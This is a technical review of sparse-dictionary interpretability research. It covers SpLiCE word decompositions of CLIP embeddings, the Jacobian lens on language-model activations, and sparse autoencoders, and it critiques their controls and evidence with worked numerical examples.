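For a photograph of a foal lying on a beach next to a horse, the largest weight, 0.10, goes to "wild horses". A phrase for black-and-white pictures gets 0.08, "mare" gets 0.07, "beach sand" 0.03 and "horse" 0.02, while "resting" and "kissing" get 0.01 each. These seven weights add up to 0.32, so the vector they build is at most 0.32 long, while the target has length 1. The vector is too short because the penalty shrinks every weight. Bhalla and colleagues rescale the finished sum, which corrects its length but not the proportions between the words. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fit with a learned dictionary, then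 refits the selected atoms without the penalty, which corrects the proportions too.

### Four conditions for a sparse code

As shown earlier, every image has an exact non-negative code on at most 512 words after centring. The open question is whether a much shorter code is enough. Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that would guarantee this. They suppose that each image or text is generated from a list ω of concept strengths and from other factors ε, such as lighting, camera angle or the choice between synonyms.

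1. Sparse content: ω has few non-zero entries.
2. No other content: the embedding depends on ω and not on ε.
3. Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of ω.
4. Alignment: an image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

If the embedding is a linear function of ω alone, it is a sum of the embeddings of single concepts, weighted by their strengths in ω. Alignment lets us replace the image embedding of each concept with its text embedding, and sparse content keeps the number of terms small. The proof also needs a fifth assumption, that each concept corresponds to an entry in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues claim only that the conditions show when a sparse decomposition is appropriate, not that they hold exactly.

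They argue that image content is sparse because real images are rarely complex, but they do not measure this sparsity. Measuring it would be hard because the number of concepts in an image depends on the vocabulary. For example, they point out that "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit".

They tested linearity by joining two inputs. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right. For text, they put one caption after the other. They then looked for the two weights that bring the weighted sum of the separate embeddings closest to the joint embedding.

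| Inputs | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | Cosine with the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

A cosine of 0.76 means that the two parts account for 58% of the joint embedding's squared length, compared with 77% for captions. Even unrelated images would agree somewhat, because all image embeddings share a common average. If any two images have a cosine of 0.3, the sum of two image embeddings has a cosine of about 0.37 with a third. The measured values are well above that, so CLIP combines joined inputs roughly by addition.

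Bhalla and colleagues also take weights near 0.5 as a sign that the joint embedding is the average of its parts, which is less convincing. The average of two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 has length 0.81, so if the joint embedding were this average rescaled to length 1, the weights would be about 0.62. The lower weights for images reflect the part of the joint embedding that neither picture explains.

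The test uses whole pictures placed side by side, whereas the linearity condition concerns concepts within one scene, such as the colour and shape of the same object. The test also doesn't show that embeddings are sparse, because the embedding of two joined images could still be the average of their separate embeddings even if every image used all 15,000 words.

Alignment doesn't hold exactly. It requires an image and its caption to have a cosine of 1, but centring only brings the averages of the two kinds of embedding together. Bhalla and colleagues report that, after centring, matching images and captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, are less similar than a word and the same word preceded by "not", which have an average cosine of 0.61.

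### The right class from the wrong vector

Bhalla and colleagues tested the words as a dictionary by comparing them with 15,000 random directions and with dictionaries of the same size that they fitted to images or captions. They measured the cosine between the original and reconstructed embeddings, and how well the reconstructions worked for zero-shot classification. Zero-shot classification embeds a text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine with the image's embedding.

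The word dictionary classified images far better than the random one. But its cosine reconstruction was poor, "often being on par with using random dictionaries". Bhalla and colleagues show this comparison as curves and do not tabulate it. They do tabulate how much accuracy the words preserve relative to the original embeddings:

| Dataset | Words per image | Accuracy, original embedding | Accuracy, reconstruction |
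|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

Using 512 atoms of almost any kind would recover the full accuracy, so recovering it with 512 words is not evidence about words. Trained classifiers are no more informative. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on the original embeddings scored 0.96 on reconstructions from 3 words, and 0.97 on both the originals and reconstructions from 117 words. Because the score barely changes between 3 and 117 words, we can't use it to determine how many words an embedding contains.

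The cosine should also be compared with a baseline. By the earlier estimate, twenty random atoms reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any vector, including the centred image. Bhalla and colleagues then add the average image back to get the final reconstruction, which raises the cosine further. If two images have an average cosine of 0.3, the average image alone has a cosine of about √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with a typical image. Adding twenty random atoms in the best proportion raises this to about 0.74. Without the random control, a reader might think the word dictionary's cosine was high, so this control is the most valuable part of the experiment.

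The two measures can disagree because classification uses only part of the embedding. The embeddings of CIFAR100's 100 class texts span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions, and the part of an image embedding perpendicular to them doesn't affect which class is chosen. Suppose, in three dimensions, that the text for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the text for "cat" is (0, 1, 0). A photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.5, 0.1, 0.86), which lies mostly along the third axis, where both texts are zero. Replacing this embedding with the one for "dog" gives a cosine of only 0.5 but the right class, while replacing it with the random atom (0, 0.4, 0.92) gives a cosine of 0.83 but the wrong class.

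A word dictionary has an advantage here that has little to do with sparsity, because it contains the names of many of the classes or words close to them. Picking the single best word for an image is itself zero-shot classification with 15,000 classes. Two results from Bhalla and colleagues fit this account. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly. Cutting a vocabulary from 10,000 words to 5,000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR100 but didn't change the cosine similarity.

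### Unnamed content or a dense embedding

Bhalla and colleagues think the reconstruction is poor because CLIP fails the condition that it encodes no other content. They argue that an embedding contains a sparse sum of words plus "non-semantic" information, such as camera angle, which the words cannot and should not reproduce. Another possible explanation is that the embedding as a whole is not sparse in words. It may hold much meaningful content spread thinly over many concepts, with the fit keeping only the twenty that are easiest to name.

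Accuracy on class names is compatible with both. The line between semantic and non-semantic content is also less clear than the explanation requires, because the codes contain phrases such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which describe the camera and the colouring of the photograph.

Two tests could separate the two readings, though Bhalla and colleagues report neither. The first is to photograph or render the same scene many times with different lighting and camera angles, and average the embeddings. If the missing part is non-semantic, averaging should largely cancel it, and the same twenty words should reconstruct the average much better than they reconstruct a single view. If the embedding is dense in meaningful content, averaging should help little. The second test is to subtract the reconstruction from the embedding and train probes on the residual. If the missing part is non-semantic,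 a probe might detect the lighting but should fail to find objects or actions in new images.

Another possible explanation is that alignment fails, and an image embedding could be a sparse sum of concept directions that differ somewhat from the directions of the corresponding words. Averaging over views wouldn't fix that. It would require a dictionary made from images, for example one in which each concept's atom is computed from many photographs of that concept.

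### Removing glasses from a face

The words in a code affect how a classifier labels the reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by setting the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and measuring accuracy on two tasks.

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, reconstruction | 0.97 | 0.88 |
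| Zero-shot, reconstruction after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on the code | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe on the code after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit removed much of the information about glasses and little of the information about gender, so the weights are selective. But the edit acts on the reconstruction, which lacks whatever the words failed to capture. Deleting the same two words from the original embedding might not hide the glasses, because the residual may also contain information about them.

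Successful editing also does not require a sparse code. In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds appear on land, so classifiers often mistake a waterbird photographed on land for a landbird. Bhalla and colleagues removed words such as "forest" and "bamboo", and accuracy on these images rose from 48% to 60%. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed background concepts from a set of 50 learned, mutually perpendicular directions, without limiting how many could be used to represent each image. This raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of birds from 38.1% to 60.7%.

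### Chosen words against learned directions

Zhao and colleagues object that a fixed vocabulary causes reconstruction errors, and they prove a lower bound on the error when the words cannot reproduce the true concept directions. The bound is zero if the words span the space, since they can then build any direction exactly, but a poor vocabulary makes the result less sparse by using more words.

Zhao and colleagues' own method finds the main axes of variation among the embeddings and then applies Varimax, a rotation that pushes each image's weights towards either large values or zero. It reconstructs embeddings substantially better than SpLiCE does with a comparable number of concepts. However, SpLiCE's k is the number of words used for one image, and the next image may use others, whereas Zhao and colleagues' k is the size of the whole dictionary. Their method also doesn't set any of an individual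 image's weights to exactly zero. Better reconstruction with 50 shared directions shows that the embeddings vary mostly within a small subspace, which could be true even if the codes were entirely dense.

They also tested whether CLIP embeddings have preferred directions. As a control, they rotated each image's vector independently, which keeps its length but destroys any direction that the images share. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs had clearly higher kurtosis and Varimax scores than the control, while embeddings of pure noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81). This is good evidence of structure, but not specifically of sparsity, because the test should also detect some distributions in which no weight is sparse. One of their own examples is a pair of Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin.

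Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) achieve much better reconstructions. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.99 with about 80% of the weights at zero. Whether that is sparse depends on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary has five times as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions, the remaining 20% equals the number of dimensions, and almost any dictionary can reconstruct an embedding exactly with that many atoms. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), SAEs with 64 active atoms explained between 68% and 83% of the variance. These figures are for activations in CLIP's inner layers, where each vector represents one patch of the image, not for the final embedding.

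Learned atoms have no names until someone inspects the inputs that activate them, so *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) instead uses SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary to examine how training a prompt changes CLIP's text embeddings.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, directly compared chosen and learned concepts in three vision models other than CLIP. The chosen concepts came from concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people have labeled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those properties. Rocchi and colleagues tested whether the directions of these labeled concepts lie in the concept cone of an SAE's atoms, which is the set of all vectors that the atoms can build with non-negative weights. They measured "coverage", the share of a direction's squared length that a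 sparse non-negative sum of atoms recovers. They also measured how well a linear function of the SAE's codes predicts the strength of the labeled concepts in each image (R²), and repeated both measurements with an untrained SAE.

| Model and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ViT, birds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
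| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionary had much higher coverage in every case. As with SpLiCE, random atoms rebuild a given vector at least as well as meaningful ones, but their codes are worse for tasks that depend on meaning. The pattern is stronger here. Random atoms have higher coverage because they point in all directions, so their cone can include most or all of the space, while training concentrates atoms where the activations are.

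On the bird images, however, even the random SAE's codes predicted the labeled concepts well. A linear function of many random measurements can recover most of what a vector contains, so predicting concepts from a code is weak evidence that its atoms correspond to those concepts. When Rocchi and colleagues allowed more atoms per image, coverage and R² rose, but individual atoms matched the directions of the labeled concepts less closely, so the number of atoms that looks best depends on the measure.

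## Language model activations written in vocabulary directions

SpLiCE takes its atoms from CLIP's text network, but the inner layers of a language model have no ready-made atoms. The model's unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, belong to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same content along other directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic derive a direction for every token at every layer from the effect that a small change in the activation has on the model's later output. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

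### From an activation to the words it promotes

Suppose we slightly change the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t of a text. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the shift is a linear function of it. The matrix of this function is called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts:

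J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts.

They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The J-lens direction for a token w is then

v(w) = J_ℓᵀ g(w),

where g(w) is the unembedding vector of w. The dot product of v(w) with an activation h equals g(w) · (J_ℓ h). Apart from a final normalization step, this estimates how much h raises the score of w at the current position or a later one. Sorting the vocabulary by this number gives a short list of words for each activation. A small step along v(w) also raises the token's score faster, on average over contexts, than an equally long step in any other direction, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out.

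The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses the concept in that particular text. Averaging over ten prompts was enough to outperform the two older methods that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

One of these, the logit lens, multiplies an inner activation directly by the unembedding vectors, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. For example, in two dimensions, let the unembedding vector for "tennis" be (1, 0), and let the later layers, on average, add three times the second coordinate to the first. The logit lens gives the activation (0, 2) a score of 0 for "tennis". The later layers turn this activation into (6, 2) on average, so its J-lens score is 6. The J-lens direction for "tennis" at the earlier layer is (1, 3).

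The other method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars". The J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below them. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the model's depth onward. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of them than either other lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets.

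Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the averaged Jacobian to ordinary least squares. The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. If h is normally distributed with mean 0, variance σ² and density p, then p′(h) = −h·p(h)/σ². For a function f, integration by parts gives

E[f′(h)] = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = E[h·f(h)]/σ².

The left side is the average slope of f, and the right side is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to f. The equality also holds in many dimensions, so for Gaussian activations the averaged Jacobian gives the best linear prediction of the final-layer vector averaged over the current and later positions. For other distributions, the two sides can differ. If f(h) = h³ and h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is 3 but the least-squares slope is 1.

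The theory is exact only for Gaussian activations, and activations built from independent sparse features are never exactly Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations both shrank towards the last layer. They take this to explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

### The J-space as a union of cones

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of J-lens directions can typically equal any activation, and in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of directions, defining the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens directions with non-negative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25.

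With k = 1, the J-space consists of rays from the origin, one for each token. With k = 2, every pair of directions adds a flat wedge between their two rays. In general, each choice of k directions gives a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

The four atoms in the tennis example form six wedges in three dimensions. The union of these wedges is not a subspace, because the sum of two points in it can lie outside it. For example, (1, 2, 0) lies in the wedge between the tennis and money atoms, and (0, 0, 1) lies along the France atom, but their sum, (1, 2, 1), lies in none of the six wedges. With 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 6 × 10⁹⁹ cones, but they still fill no volume as long as k is smaller than the number of dimensions.

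A real activation is therefore the sum of a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the union, and a remainder. Searching 10⁹⁹ cones for the nearest point is infeasible, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a greedy method similar to orthogonal matching pursuit. Its choice among similar directions can be somewhat arbitrary. For example, when the model solved an arithmetic problem with the intermediate result 21, the directions selected around that step included those for "26" and "29".

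Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-lens directions are part of a larger dictionary of features, most of which have no single-token name. On this view, the whole activation might be sparse in the larger dictionary even if only a small part of it is sparse in the vocabulary.

### Counting the active directions

To choose k, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions with an equal number of random directions. They built longer and longer non-negative codes from each set and found the point where the next J-lens direction improved the reconstruction less than the next random direction did. They call the number of directions at this point the occupancy.

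Suppose, for example, that the first four J-lens directions explain 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% of an activation's variance, and the first four random directions explain 0.60%, 0.58%, 0.56% and 0.54%. The fourth J-lens direction explains less than the fourth random one, so the occupancy is 3. The first three J-lens directions together explain 7% of the variance and the first three random ones explain 1.74%, so the excess is 5.26%.

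In Claude, the occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at a median of about 25. When Gurnee and colleagues set the number of directions to the median occupancy in each of five middle layers, the excess variance was never more than 10%.

This stopping rule favors the J-lens. Each J-lens direction adds more than its random counterpart up to the stopping point and less after it, assuming the two curves cross only once. The excess over random directions is therefore largest at the stopping point, so longer or shorter codes would not have given stronger evidence of sparsity in a typical activation.

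Random directions explain an appreciable share of the variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, the best random direction would have a squared cosine of about 0.0047 with any given activation. By the same rough method as before, 25 random directions would explain about 11% of the activation's squared length. The J-lens directions could then explain up to about 21% in total. Elsewhere in the paper, Gurnee and colleagues give 10% as the upper limit for the J-space component itself, without mentioning the subtraction. Under both interpretations, most of the variance lies outside the J-space.

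Twenty-five active directions can also represent fewer than 25 concepts. When the model had read only the word "shark", the top J-lens words included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at any time across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was in the top 25 across those layers after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. A category can thus take up many directions at once, because no single vocabulary direction represents it.

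### Which random directions

The occupancy test depends on its control, which Gurnee and colleagues describe only as "random directions" when they explain the test. They describe the controls for other analyses more specifically. They used isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point any way, to measure how strongly the next layer amplifies the J-lens directions, and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens directions to study attention heads. To analyse SAE atoms, they used covariance-matched random directions, which favour the same axes as the real vectors.

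If the directions in the occupancy test were isotropic, the control was weak, because activations vary much more along some axes than others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a participation ratio of about 24 for its baseline language model, meaning the variance was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 24 axes. A dictionary whose atoms are concentrated along the same axes as the activations will reconstruct them better than an isotropic one, even if its atoms have no meaning.

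Such a dictionary could produce roughly the results that Gurnee and colleagues report. Suppose 100,000 meaningless atoms point in random directions within the same 400 of a model's 4,096 dimensions, and every activation has a quarter of its squared length in those 400 dimensions. The best atom has a squared cosine of about 0.047 with that part of the activation, so it explains about 1.2% of the whole activation. The best isotropic direction explains 0.47%. Each atom leaves less to explain in the 400 dimensions, and after about 22 atoms, the next one explains less than the next isotropic direction. The meaningless dictionary has by then explained about 16% of the activation, and the isotropic one about 10%. The test would give an occupancy of 22 and an excess of about 7%.

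A finding by Gurnee and colleagues counts against this explanation. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers, where the J-lens directions collapse into a small subspace, and reaches 25 in the middle layers, where they spread over most of the dimensions. The middle-layer directions could still align slightly with the main axes of the activations, which would be enough to produce an excess of a few percent. A covariance-matched control would test this directly, but a random rotation would not, because it preserves the angles between the J-lens directions while removing any alignment with those axes. Until someone runs the matched control, it is safer to treat 25 directions and 10% of the variance as upper estimates.

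### A small component with a large effect

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the output. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component with k = 16 and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

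Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the weights on soccer and another sport, such as rugby, in its activation. For example, if the directions for soccer and rugby are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3, 0, 5) has weight 3 on soccer, weight 0 on rugby, and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two weights gives (1.8, 2.4, 5), which has weight 3 on rugby, weight 0 on soccer, and the same remainder.

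Gurnee and colleagues made these swaps with the pure J-lens directions and with each part of the concept vectors, rescaling every change to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new word entered the model's five most likely outputs.

| Swap along | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |
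| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect comes from later layers using the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space.

This contrast follows partly from how the split is defined. Gurnee and colleagues formally define the J-space component as a perpendicular projection onto the selected directions, so the remainder r satisfies v(w) · r = 0 for every selected token w. This product is also the average first-order effect of r on the score of w. If "rugby" is among the 16 tokens selected for the concept of rugby, the remainder therefore cannot raise the average score of "rugby" to first order, whatever information it contains. The experiment measures whether the model says exactly that word, so a low success rate for the remainder is unsurprising.

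Swaps avoid this problem when the answer is a different word from the one swapped. The model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, with the intermediate results 21 and 42. Swapping 21 for 63 changed the model's top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number had different effects depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so later layers must have computed with it. Such swaps worked better for some subjects than for others. In questions about countries, 42 of 48 swaps produced the answer that fitted the new country, but none of the 48 swaps in questions about relations between numbers worked at normal strength.

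Gurnee and colleagues traced how the parts of earlier activations contributed to the answer in the arithmetic problem and found that most of the influence went through the remainders. Swapping the operands 4 and 17 along their J-lens directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the model performed the first addition outside the J-space.

They also trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the J-space component from the probe directions. Past-tense sentences still moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, even when "past" was far down the J-lens ranking. The model's next-word predictions fitted the tense, so it represented and used a property that did not appear in the sparse code.

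In the middle layers, a small component of the activation has a sparse code on vocabulary directions, although the doubt about the control remains. This component strongly affects the model's output and some of its computation. The experiments do not establish that the whole activation is sparse in this dictionary, and the component's low share of the variance is evidence against it. The remainder could be sparse in another dictionary or dense in all of them. SAE atoms give some indication of how much the vocabulary directions leave out. After excluding atoms that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the rest were clearly aligned with a few J-lens directions in any layer.

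### Replications and critiques

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who relabeled the Othello pieces, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which is public, at Anthropic's request. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He expects many of the concepts there to have no single-token name, and he doesn't consider the J-lens directions canonical. If he is right, the number of active vocabulary directions may differ considerably from the number of features in use.

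Nanda also suggests why directions based on future words should work. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before later text shows which ones are relevant. Many later circuits may use a retrieved fact, so storing it along one consistent direction is efficient, and some of those circuits will output the word itself. This explanation fits Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of several versions of the lens. Nanda reads that comparison as showing that most of the advantage over the logit lens came from including later positions.

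Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the Jacobian. Swapping directions in the naming task had a weak but positive effect. The results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated well, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could plausibly explain the failures. Their list of experiments does not include the occupancy test or the split between the J-space component and the remainder, so the main evidence on sparsity still comes from Anthropic's own models.

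The results on two-step questions show how a successful swap can mislead, since it might change the answer even if the model never used the intermediate step. For example, given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", swapping France for another country may change the answer from Paris to that country's capital. This would suggest that the model first identified France and then looked up its capital. But if the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus an offset for capitals, as in the word analogies, swapping the countries also swaps the capitals directly.

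One way to check for a real intermediate step is to compare swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, in this case the capital. In Claude's middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept worked much better, which Nanda accepts as evidence that the step is real. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris.

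A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Claude. This need not contradict the results on Claude, since Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and did not determine whether small ones have a comparable J-space.

Yan and colleagues also describe the J-lens as sparse in a different sense. For each pair of positions in a text, they used the squared size of the Jacobian to measure how strongly the activation at the first position affects the final-layer vector at the second. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these were pairs of the same or neighbouring positions, where the model was preparing its next token. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

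Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest pairs. They scored it by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words. The score rose from 18.7 with all pairs to 22.1 with the top 20%, but fell to 16.5 with the top 1%. They describe the work as unfinished. Their finding concerns which positions in a text influence one another, and it doesn't limit how many directions an activation at an influential position can use.

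## Dictionaries learned from the data, and what chance can match

Word embeddings and vocabulary directions leave much of each representation unexplained. The rest might be a sparse combination of atoms that researchers didn't think to include, so they also fit dictionaries to the representations themselves.

When the dictionary is learned rather than chosen in advance, the claim under test is only that most representations have a sparse code on *some* set of atoms, not on a particular set. This is easier to satisfy, because training searches through an enormous number of dictionaries for one that gives good codes. The SAEs below are too small to have one atom for every training text, the extreme case mentioned earlier. One of them has 73,728 atoms and 500 million training tokens, or about 6,800 tokens per atom, so it has to use regularities in the data.

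Low dimensionality can also help a dictionary reconstruct the representations. Suppose they form a dense Gaussian cloud that fills only 160 of 2,304 dimensions. The dictionary can then hold 160 pairs of atoms, with the two atoms in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one axis of the cloud. With non-negative weights, a vector needs at most one atom from each pair, so it has an exact code with k = 160 even though the cloud is not sparse. An SAE can always use this construction, so its reconstruction at a given k should count as evidence of sparsity only if it beats PCA with k axes.

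### From photographs to language models

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of nature photographs by minimizing the sum of reconstruction error and a penalty on dense codes. The learned atoms were short edges, each with its own position and orientation. They resembled the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to, which suggested that the brain might use a sparse code too.

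Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings in 2018. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. With 2,000 learned atoms and at most five per word, they split "tie" into atoms for clothing and sports results, among others. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs to do the same for the activations of language models, with far larger dictionaries.

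### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a representation f into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate representation f̂:

z = σ(E(f − b) + c)

f̂ = Az + b

The rows of E are encoder vectors, the columns of A are the atoms, b and c are learned constants, and σ is an activation function that sets many entries to zero. Researchers call each entry of the code, together with its encoder vector and its atom, a latent. Training adjusts E, A, b and c to make the following quantity small on average:

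‖f − f̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The second term is the L1 penalty, which SpLiCE also uses. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every weight would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the atoms must keep a fixed length. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, scales each atom back to length 1 after every training step.

Newer SAEs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK selects the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so each input keeps k entries only on average. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the number of non-zero entries.

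The headline from the tennis example shows why the encoder needs vectors of its own. Its representation was f = (3, 2, 1), with the code 1·a₁ + 3·a₄. If the encoder used the atoms themselves, their dot products with f would be 3, 2, 1 and 3.67. Keeping the two largest would give 3a₁ + 3.67a₄ = (5.44, 2.44, 1.22), which is far too long because the two atoms overlap. Encoder vectors (1, −1, 0) for tennis and (0, 0, 3) for victory give the correct weights, 1 and 3. But they also wrongly give a victory weight of 3 to a headline that only mentions France, (0, 0, 1).

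An SAE's encoder is a set of linear probes followed by a simple non-linearity, so it has much the same limits as the linear readout that Garg and colleagues analysed. It can miss a sparse code that a slower method such as basis pursuit would find, so a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the representations are dense.

A small k doesn't prove that activations are sparse either. A TopK SAE with k = 32 returns at most 32 active latents for every input, even a list of random numbers. With the L1 penalty, researchers choose λ to get the k they want, as in SpLiCE. "Each activation consists of 32 features" therefore describes a setting, and only the error that remains at that k can provide evidence about the network.

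### How much a given k explains

The usual measure of success is explained variance:

1 − (the average of ‖f − f̂‖²) / (the average of ‖f − the mean representation‖²).

It is 0 for an SAE that always returns the mean, and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the 73,728-atom SAEs mentioned above on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. With an average of 160 active atoms, the SAEs explained 85% of the variance in layer 12 and 89% in layer 19. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, 160 active atoms out of 131,072 explained about 81%. The number of active atoms was therefore 4–7% of the number of dimensions, and they left between a tenth and a fifth of the variance unexplained.

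As dictionaries grow, their reconstruction error falls along a power law, apparently towards a constant above zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI observed this and speculated that activations contain a component with denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from their observation.

Engels and colleagues examined the remainder, which they call dark matter, in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the SAE's error vector from the original activation, and tested it on held-out activations. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variance. Larger and smaller SAEs tended to make their largest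 errors on the same tokens.

If an SAE ignored the third coordinate, its error for (3, 2, 1) would be (0, 0, 1), and a linear function could predict that error perfectly. This kind of error could come from a dense component that the SAE fails to learn, or from a sparse feature that has no atom yet but that a probe can read. We therefore can't tell from the linearly predictable part of the error whether what the SAE missed is sparse.

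In the middle layers, the share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear function explained stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude with k fixed. New SAEs trained on this "nonlinear" part of the error reconstructed it worse than SAEs trained on the linear part did, and their latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that still lack an atom than the linear part does. When they replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, the greedy method from the J-lens study, the nonlinear error shrank only very slightly. A bad encoder can therefore explain only a little of it, unless gradient pursuit fails on the same inputs.

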